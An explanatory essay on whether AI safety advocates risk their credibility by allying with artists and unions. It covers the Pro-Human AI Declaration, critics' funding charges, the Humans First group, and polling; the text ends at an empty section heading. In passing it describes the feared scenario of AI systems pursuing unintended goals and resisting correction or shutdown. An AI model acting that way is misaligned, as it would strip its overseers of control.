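# Reputational Risks of Tying AI Safety to the Creative and Labor Backlash Against AI

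## Who are the two camps, and what ties them together?

Two groups now campaign against the way companies build and sell artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates are mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and extinction. The creative and labor backlash is opposition to AI from artists, writers, performers, unions and workers over consent, pay, jobs and the quality of culture. The two groups formed separately, with different members and different ideas of what is going wrong, but they have begun to sign the same documents and attend the same meetings. The most prominent result is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. A safety organization convened the effort, and actors' and teachers' unions, church bodies, progressives and conservatives signed the declaration.

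These ties carry a risk, because a legislator or engineer who sees a warning about extinction alongside a protest against computer-generated actors may attribute both to a dislike of machines. The ties could also help, since artists and workers are numerous, have a grievance the public already understands, and have allies in legislatures.

### What each camp fears and wants

Scientists lead the safety camp. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the quarrel over AI, names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computing; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. It also names Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds AI systems, so the camp ranges from people who want to stop building powerful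 AI to people who want to build it carefully. Opponents call all of them "doomers". The camp's main fear is that a system more capable than people could pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction or shutdown.

The safety camp's fears lead it to demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to halt artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) until effective regulation exists. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, is collecting signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements. It is doing so as part of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign fronted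 by popular video creators.

Few of these people dislike technology. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, began studying biology alongside her astrophysics degree, hoping to extend human life. She then put the degree on hold because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes her as no technophobe. Tegmark talks about AI's "incredible opportunities" as well as its dangers.

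The backlash starts from things that have already happened. Artists found that companies had trained image generators on their work without asking, and in 2022 they covered the portfolio site ArtStation with protest images. Performers worry that studios will replace them with synthetic ones. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reports one response from SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcasters. The union wants a charge on such characters, nicknamed after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". The tax would make the technology more expensive but leave it legal. In SAG-AFTRA's account of a conference on AI and workers' rights, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, describes the wider strategy as seeking protections in collective bargaining agreements and in state and federal law.

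The two camps' vocabulary overlaps more than their worries do. Woody Schultz, who chairs the union's AI task force, called AI "more of an existential threat" for writers and performers in remarks SAG-AFTRA released with a podcast. Schultz meant the survival of an occupation, whereas when Yudkowsky or Bengio speaks of existential risk, they mean the survival of humanity or its control over its own future. A listener who hears both phrases could understandably confuse them.

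The two camps agree on many remedies. Both prefer binding law to company promises, want developers to be held accountable for harm, and want people to be able to overrule machines. But they disagree about what would count as success. If a company built a system that obeyed every instruction, never deceived anyone and wrote every screenplay in Hollywood, a safety advocate with no other concerns would be greatly relieved, while screenwriters would be out of work. Conversely, the unions would win most of what they bargain for if every laboratory licensed its training data and paid performers properly, but that would barely change the chance of losing control of a superhuman system.

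The two camps also differ over how seriously to take the industry's claims. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, tells journalists to stop "parroting" corporate talk of inevitability and calls the promised productivity gains unfounded so far. It accepts that safety protocols and risk assessments are necessary, but says they miss the main issue, which is who holds power over the technology and who gains from it. Safety advocates have to take the claims about capability more seriously, because their argument about extinction has force only if the companies can build roughly what they say they are building.

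### The Luddites and their name

People accused of fearing machines have long been called Luddites. On March 11, 1811, stocking-makers in Arnold, near Nottingham in England, destroyed 63 wide knitting frames, which made cheap, shoddy goods and undercut the skilled trade. War with France had driven up food prices, and the law forbade workers to form unions. Over the next two years the attacks spread to Yorkshire, among the croppers who finished woollen cloth by hand, and to Lancashire, where steam looms threatened the weavers' jobs. The rioters signed their letters "General Ludd", after Ned Ludd, a textile worker who had supposedly smashed two frames in 1779.

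The Luddites chose their targets. A band commonly wrote to an owner first with demands about wages, apprenticeships or the quality of goods, and broke the machines if the owner refused. This was a form of bargaining for people who had no lawful way to bargain. Luddites also ambushed and killed a mill owner. The government sent about 12,000 troops, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and courts hanged or transported dozens of people. The movement was over by about 1816.

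People remember the Luddites for breaking machines and have forgotten their bargaining. Economists call the belief that new technology causes permanent unemployment the "Luddite fallacy". In 1959 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution. People now use the word in a similar way, to imply that an objection comes from ignorance and so needs no answer.

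Some critics of AI call themselves Luddites on purpose. The Brookings commentary, which draws on Brian Merchant's history *Blood in the Machine*, presents the Luddites as technically expert craftsmen who objected to the terms on which owners introduced machines. On this view, a Luddite today is someone who refuses to let corporations alone decide how AI enters workplaces and schools. The historical account holds up well. But most listeners know the word only as an insult, and even in its restored sense it fits safety advocates awkwardly, because the Luddites' quarrel was about who owned the looms and who profited from them, whereas Yudkowsky would object to superintelligence even if a workers' cooperative owned it.

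### Reputational risk and the five kinds of tie

Reputational risk here means a loss of credibility with a particular audience that comes from the alliance rather than from the advocate's own claims. A loss counts only if it would not have happened had the advocate made the same claims without the ally. If a congressional aide stops reading a letter at the word "extinction", the loss doesn't count, because the aide would have stopped there with no union involved. It does count if the aide would have read on but sees a union's logo and assumes the letter is about jobs.

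Much of the existing hostility to safety advocates is not about ties to the creative and labor backlash. According to eNCA, the technology investors around Marc Andreessen complain of a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse it of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. The first complaint is about the advocates' beliefs. The second is about ties to industry, and an alliance with the actors' union might even weaken it. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House also accuse the Future of Life Institute of a "doomerism" that would slow innovation and hand the lead to China, according to Dawn. That complaint is about the institute's program and would make sense even if the institute had no ties to actors.

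The words "with a particular audience" also matter. A signature from a teachers' union may put off an investor and reassure a teacher, and these effects don't cancel out because reputation is separate with each audience.

How much of an ally's reputation a group takes on should depend on how closely the two are tied. The weakest tie is parallel criticism, which requires no contact. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, found that her union's guidelines for AI in schools closely resembled the Future of Life Institute's views. The two had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", she told Nguyen (2026) in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article for The Verge. Journalists can link such parallel criticisms themselves, and safety advocates cannot prevent this by declining invitations. The Huck feature,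 for example, moves within a few paragraphs from Rehman's fear of extinction to job cuts at Barclays and artists' scraped work.

The Declaration is the main joint statement with signers from both camps, but the backlash also has statements of its own. Consumer, privacy, environmental and labor organizations signed a July 2025 statement on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. At least two of them, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Economic Security Project, later signed the Declaration.

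Supporting the same bill ties the two camps more closely, because each group has to defend the same clauses to the same lawmakers. SAG-AFTRA and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety both backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties for the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Shared funding or staff connects the two camps for longer than any one text or bill. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, belongs to Humanity AI, a $500 million program. According to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement, the program's ten foundations support the arts and labor, among other fields. Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute are also both on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organizations. So one funder is involved in both camps, but the connection is still fairly loose, much looser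 than if a safety group were paying a union's organizers.

The strongest tie is to adopt an ally's own demand, such as a boycott of image generators or a ban on synthetic performers. In the clearest case, artists adopted a safety demand. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The opposite case, in which safety advocates adopt artists' demands, matters more for the advocates' reputation. Team Human goes partway by taking up artists' grievance without their demands. Its organizers ask how many artists must compete with "copies of themselves", but the statement that visitors sign concerns only the slowdown. If a safety group did call for a boycott of AI art, the risk would also fit the definition of reputational risk less well, because the demand would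 be one of the group's own claims.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute organized the Declaration. Tegmark invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and by Nguyen's account none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The institute's copy of the text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is dated January 26 to 28. Weingarten took part in the drafting, which had begun in earlier workshops, but could not travel to New Orleans. Every provision won the approval of at least 94 percent of those present. The institute published the Declaration on March 4, alongside an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states.

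The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures program, called this "a very deliberate design choice", saying that corporate interests tend to take over any meeting they attend. By contrast, the institute's previous set of principles, from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, was endorsed by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now head rival AI developers. Their support gave the institute a credibility among engineers and investors that a teachers' union cannot provide. But Mustafa Suleyman, whom Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, identifies as the head of Microsoft's AI business, has since signed the new principles.

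The 33 principles fall under five headings. The first, on keeping humans in charge, contains most of the safety camp's program. The signers want off-switches on powerful systems and independent review of highly autonomous ones before development. They would forbid designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction. They would also prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The other four headings cover monopolies and bailouts; the protection of children and the labeling of AI-generated content; privacy and a refusal of legal personhood for AI; and company liability, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

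The document largely omits what the backlash most wants. It has no principle on copyright, wages or collective bargaining. The nearest equivalents are a right to delete one's personal data from training sets, a line about sharing prosperity broadly, and a requirement of democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work. The unions came to a document built around the safety advocates' concerns. A critic who wants to show that the Future of Life Institute has taken up the artists' cause will find little in it to quote.

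The most prominent labor signers are the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The AFL-CIO itself, the largest federation of American unions, did not sign, and The Verge had to correct its report on this after the organizers supplied wrong information. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association signed, as did Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies for training on licensed work. PauseAI, ControlAI and the youth-led group Encode signed from the safety side. Several employees of the Center for AI Safety signed as individuals, but the center itself did not. The conservative signers include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the populist group Humans First. Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed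 from the left.

By December 5, 2026, the list had reached 908 people and 313 organizations. The second figure overstates organizational support because it includes a travel website, many one-person consultancies and several duplicate names. The well-known signers are a broad group, but the length of the list adds little evidence of that breadth.

The text does not oppose AI as such. The preamble describes a "better path" on which "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" strengthen human abilities and bring health and prosperity. The principles include an objection to monopolies, partly because they stifle innovation, and a call for developers to work on real problems. A critic's best evidence is the clause on superintelligence because, as Tegmark told reporters, the leading companies openly say they mean to build it. It is fair to say that the signers oppose the industry's declared goal,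 at least until the conditions are met.

Signatories also commit to less than a headline suggests. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, only the institute signs the preamble, while the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles that follow. A union can point to that wording if a member asks why it endorsed a halt to superintelligence, and a safety group can do the same if asked about bailouts.

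The Declaration's promotion is harsher than its text. In the press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, described the movement as "an immune response" to Silicon Valley. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative signer, used the same release to accuse Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" against the family. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition from the international campaign group Ekō, says it is "no wonder" many people call themselves "anti-AI", before steering them toward what it presents as a better path. It also criticizes media full of "slop" and billionaires who treat the world as a laboratory. Far more people read petitions than read a list of 33 principles, and someone who met the Declaration through this one could easily take it for a protest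 against AI.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is separate from the Declaration, though they share some leaders and the term "pro-human". Aguirre is one of the coalition's founders, as is Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, an organization that campaigns for people's control over their data. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, signed the Declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. The steering committee has five member organizations, including Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, but no unions. The coalition coordinates policy work, tests campaign messages, and plans to design its own "safe, open, and fair" AI system.

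## How do critics use the association?

Critics of AI safety advocates write about who pays them, which party they secretly favor, and whether they believe what they tell the public. These critics rarely attack advocates for associating with artists, and they cite the wider backlash against AI mainly as evidence of the advocates' bad faith.

### The charge of opportunism

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay for the magazine Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) directly addresses how safety advocates relate to the creative and labor backlash. He describes the doomers as one of several factions trying to cripple AI through regulation. Hollywood unions are another, and in his view they oppose generative AI for the same reason dockworkers oppose automated ports: they want employers to need as many people as possible. He considers those who want to limit "AI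 slop", meaning cheap machine-made content, the heirs of the moralists who attacked novels, comic books and television. He writes that some doomers call these other factions Luddites, some favor "alliances of convenience", and many are somewhere in between.

On this account, the association helps the other factions at the doomers' expense. The doomers have the most sophisticated arguments and the endorsements of famous scientists, so everyone else who dislikes AI tries to borrow their authority. The doomers first called their cause "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" after people with smaller worries than extinction took over the name. The same thing happened to "AI alignment". Yudkowsky then coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could co-opt, but hardly anyone used it.

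A safety advocate could accept this argument without accepting the rest of the essay. If the advocate's main asset is one clear claim backed by eminent scientists, campaigning with people who mean something else by "safety" will make that claim less clear, even if no critic points it out. Artists and unions are probably not the main source of this confusion, though, since they campaign mostly on consent, pay and jobs and have little reason to use the word "alignment".

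Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more concerned with honesty. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a March 2026 letter to readers, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to an "anti-AI coalition" whose members survey the public to find whichever messages turn people against AI. As evidence, he cites a large British message test: warnings of extinction did badly, AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage did better, and job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng expects a flood of arguments on these themes. He takes all these subjects seriously, but fears that one-sided campaigning will produce bad law, as he believes it did when oil companies spread fear of nuclear power and so prolonged the use of dirtier fuels. He therefore supports federal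 preemption, a national rule that would override state laws on AI.

Suppose a group wants to stop superintelligence, learns that this goal doesn't move voters, and campaigns on screenwriters' jobs instead. The voters it recruits would be supporting a policy for a reason the group considers secondary, and the group might abandon the screenwriters once another message polls better. Ng is right that this would be a kind of deception, and some people in the safety movement have come close to recommending it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* openly argues for a broad coalition that would "channel people's anxiety and anger into political action".

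But Ng names no group that campaigns on a concern it doesn't hold. Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself, because someone who worries about both jobs and extinction may reasonably start with the worry the listener shares. Some of the recruiting is also open about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups were courting popular video creators, and that ControlAI had worked with some on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Such titles are crude marketing, but they reflect what the group actually worries about.

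Ng judges speakers partly by whether their positions stay consistent. Artists have complained about unlicensed training since 2022, so the alliance exposes them to a charge of inconsistency far less than it exposes a safety advocate who took up their complaint only after reading the results of a message test.

### The charge of hidden money

Other critics say that donors manufactured the public's dislike of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has funded much AI safety work. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article, traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk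 from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes more than $1 billion of spending to a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. She calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

The donations are real, and Open Philanthropy didn't deny them. It told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that technology has greatly improved human life. Sacks goes further and claims the money changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so the gap is very weak evidence of the donors' influence.

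Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection to Roytburg. Most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaire donors talk about superintelligence. If the donors had bought public opinion, one would expect the public to share their fear. Sacks could borrow from Ng and answer that the donors now pay for other messages, but he would then have to show that they fund campaigns about jobs or culture.

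Weiss-Blatt has criticized a funding link of this kind, though not one involving artists. Writing for Techdirt about a documentary on AI, she objected that the film places Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology midway between the doomers and the enthusiasts. The center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion". In such cases the ally's reputation suffers more than the funder's, because the ally had seemed independent. A musicians' union that took a safety group's money would run the same risk, and its members' long-held grievance would look bought.

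### Humans First

Critics have combined the charges of hidden money and false packaging most fully against Humans First, an American campaign group. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the group to talks in 2025 between the Center for AI Safety and Joe Allen, then a technology correspondent for Steve Bannon's War Room podcast. Allen objects to AI as part of "transhumanism", the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits. He doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but he thought the doomers' warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, the center's managing director, and a colleague incorporated Humans First in California. The center supported it in its early months and lent it money.

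Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with a right wing led by Amy Kremer and a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer. Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, had helped obtain the permit for the rally before the January 6, 2021, Capitol riot. When a reporter from Spitfire News attended a town hall in a Manhattan church in March, the three organizers who spoke all had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in a back corner. Audience members talked about entry-level jobs, children's learning and patients who take their problems to chatbots. The organizers also told them that AI might kill everyone, and when the reporter asked about funding, one organizer named the Center for AI Safety. They evidently weren't hiding the fear of extinction or the group's origin from anyone who asked.

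A month later, Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing was to form a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner's Rob Crilly that left and right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). According to Transformer, criticism from technology investors and their allies also seems to have played a significant part in the split. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, and McCoy has also left.

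The most detailed attack is Jordan Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier. Schachtel also advises Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group with ties to the AI industry. He called Humans First astroturf, meaning an organized campaign made to look spontaneous. He argued that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them, so they recruited well-known conservatives to front a program of regulation. He cited the founders' jobs at the Center for AI Safety, the more than $12 million that the center had received from Coefficient Giving, and the group's website, which mentioned neither. He called the whole program "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Sacks repeated the phrase.

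Schachtel is right about the group's origins, and a conservative who joined without knowing them has some reason to feel misled. His charge of "censorship" has much less support. He asserts that safety groups want to control what AI systems may say, but he quotes no proposal from Humans First that would do so.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that she didn't know who he was. Her reply doesn't fully answer the charge. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer that he recommended Kremer after people at the center asked him who could lead the conservative half. By the summer, Humans First had not repaid the center's loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. She is more convincing about her own motives. She has a long record as a Trump loyalist and says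 stories of chatbots manipulating children drew her to the subject. Safety advocates disagreed about how to respond. At least one conservative member of Humans First wanted the movement to hit back at officials who smeared it, while others put more hope in fair-minded outsiders than in rebuttals.

Dropping the left wing did not end the attacks. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, pointed to organizers who had worked on climate campaigns or to elect Kamala Harris. It also emphasized the group's use of Action Network, a digital organizing platform that markets itself to progressives. In July, Curtis (2026) made a similar accusation in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, published on Townhall, another conservative site. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of an industry-backed super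 PAC, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. Transformer judged that the rebranding had, if anything, inflamed conservative critics. But the group had also turned to protests against data centers by then, so the rebranding can't be the only cause.

Humans First's conservative identity also worried some on the left. Before a July protest against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some progressives wrote to a local organizer, Renee Spaziani, that they feared the group stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. More than 30 people came anyway. Hardly any of those who spoke to Transformer knew more about Humans First than its name, and Spaziani learned of Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist that day. The dispute over who had founded and funded the group mattered a great deal to investors, officials and political writers, but it barely reached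 the protesters.

In this case, critics tied Humans First to effective altruists, climate campaigners and the Capitol riot, but not to artists or unions. Each link was meant to make the group seem alien to a particular kind of Republican.

### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).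 Jan Leike's very similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million.

Coxon was an engineer with no artists or unions beside him, so the response to him suggests what critics say when that association is missing. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) wrote that Coxon had been a doomer long before he joined the laboratories and had timed his exit with help from an effective altruist network, though he granted that Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It compared people who want outside evaluators in AI companies to the "censorship industry" that the foundation believes grew up around social media.

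In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, describes using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of all nine had long circulated, but each became much more common just after Coxon's post. An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slower pace appeared in the same period and probably explains the interest in METR.

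Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or organizations with a stake in the outcome. Johnston lists the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, and the White House. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". Other frequent posters had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

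The analysis is good evidence that people close to the industry pushed these arguments hard. It can't show what share of the criticism came from them, because Johnston picked accounts already promoting the narrative rather than a random sample of people discussing AI. The timing is also ambiguous, because a spike after a post with 173 million views could come from a coordinated campaign or from annoyed people who had never spoken to one another. Johnston campaigns against the companies whose allies the analysis covers, and the choice of keywords and categories depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. Johnston does concede that safety groups are well funded too and deserve skepticism.

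### Which attacks need artists or unions?

Very few of these attacks count as reputational risk in the sense defined earlier, because critics would make nearly all of them even if the advocates had no ties to artists or unions. The insult "Luddite" comes closest to the popular image of the backlash. David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, said on the All-In podcast that the expectation of mass job losses "is a Luddite idea", according to Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026). He was answering a claim about employment that many safety advocates don't make.

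| Line of attack | Who uses it | Would it exist without a tie to artists or labor? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy effective altruists manufacture distrust of AI | Sacks, Weiss-Blatt | Yes; it concerns donors |
| Warnings help leading AI companies shut out rivals | Ng, accounts studied by Johnston | Yes; it concerns ties to industry |
| Outside evaluators are would-be censors | Foundation for Freedom Online | Yes; it concerns a policy and the people who would carry it out |
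| Existing liability law is enough | Accounts studied by Johnston | Yes; it is an argument about policy |
| Doomers inspired the founding of the laboratories they fear | Landau-Taylor | Yes; it concerns their own record |
| The movement is a front for the left | Schachtel, Berrien, Curtis | Yes, but unions would supply more evidence |
| Campaigners use whatever message alarms people | Ng | Partly; jobs are one of several such messages |
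| Other causes take over the name and authority of AI safety | Landau-Taylor | Partly; any ally with a different aim could do it |
| Fear of AI is Luddism | Friedberg | Mostly no, in the form aimed at claims about jobs |

The dates support this sorting. Landau-Taylor wrote a year before the New Orleans meeting that approved the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Sacks complained of a Doomer Industrial Complex two months before the meeting, so the Declaration can't have provoked either of them. Critics would still attack effective altruist funding if every union withdrew its signature from the Declaration.

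An alliance with labor could still make some existing attacks more persuasive, especially the claim that the movement is a front for the left. In an early example from The Dossier, Schachtel cites the Declaration's signers as proof of "carefully engineered gatherings" and lists the AFL-CIO beside Bannon and Beck, although the federation had not signed. Schachtel wanted to show that the bipartisanship was staged, and was not concerned with whether unions are hostile to machines. A union's name helps critics of this kind, but Berrien made a similar attack without one, citing a piece of organizing software.

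If safety advocates never mentioned jobs, Ng could still support the charge with the examples of warfare, the environment and children. But advocates can largely choose whether to invite Friedberg's insult. Those who warn only about loss of control may be called doomers. If they also predict mass unemployment to please a union, they may be called Luddites too, and they have to defend a labor market forecast that their original argument did not need.

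The alliance may also protect AI safety groups from one criticism. Critics on the left suspect that companies talk about catastrophe for their own purposes, and Legum (2026) directs this suspicion at Amodei and Elon Musk in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* The accusation is harder to make against a group that sides with the trade unions opposing those companies.

A count of published attacks may understate the reputational risk. The ties to artists and unions are recent and mostly loose, so critics have had little to attack. They would have more if a prominent safety group called for a ban on synthetic performers. Critics also choose their material for an audience, and those quoted here were mostly addressing Republicans, who are more likely to respond to an attack on a left-wing billionaire than to one on an audiobook narrator. Finally, people who write attacks had usually made up their minds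 already, and the count misses people who are put off but say nothing, such as an engineer who stops reading a letter because it carries a union's logo.

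## Does being called anti-technology cost support?

Polls and experiments can detect some losses of support that don't show up in published attacks. Being called "anti-technology" hurts an advocate only among people who believe the label and think less of anyone it fits. The evidence on this is far better for the general public than for officials, AI researchers or funders.

### The general public

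Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said it was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too quickly".

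About eight in ten adults also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on the poll. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. The central demands of the safety camp and the unions are therefore about equally popular, and each has similar support in both parties.

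The public also says it worries about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. That wording makes it easy to agree, since a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". When asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent more about AI agents acting on their own. The policy answers are harder to attribute to wording. Eighty-six percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted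 them to slow down.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of American adults to see how far results like these depend on the question asked. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them volunteer. One of them, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, also found that 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

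| Pollster | Dates in 2026 and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11; 3,270 adults | 9% positive; a larger share negative |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23; 1,397 adults, by telephone | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | 42% expect a negative effect on the country over ten years, 17% a positive one |
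| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

Question wording affects the results. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37 percent of people chose it, which left fewer to pick a side. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. The gap has also widened in Pew's polling, where concern outweighed excitement by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021 and now does so by more than five to one. These two figures are not perfectly comparable because the 2021 question included a short definition of AI that the later one left out.

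The polls don't show that "anti-technology" has stopped being an insult, because they measure what people think of AI, not what they think of those who campaign against it. Many of the people polled also like using AI. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about one in four Americans use chatbots every day, yet more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a similar pattern across countries that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring. Even in the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults thought it highly important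 for the government to promote technological innovation.

A typical skeptic may well use a chatbot for help with work emails and still tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down. That person already agrees with much of what safety advocates want, but may still not support a campaign that seems to be against technology.

When an investor or a White House adviser calls someone a Luddite, much of the public has reason to discount the source. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and in the same poll 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it. This distrust weakens the attack, but it doesn't make the target more likable.

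Several critics present the safety movement as a front for the left, so differences between liberals and conservatives matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in 2026. YouGov surveys people who sign up to answer questions, a method Roser excluded, but it asked about the same fear in both years. The conservative figure barely changed, so there is no sign that the safety movement's new allies drove conservatives away. More conservatives might have become worried if the cause had looked less left-wing, but Trump's opposition to a slowdown could explain the gap just as well.

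### Experiments on activists

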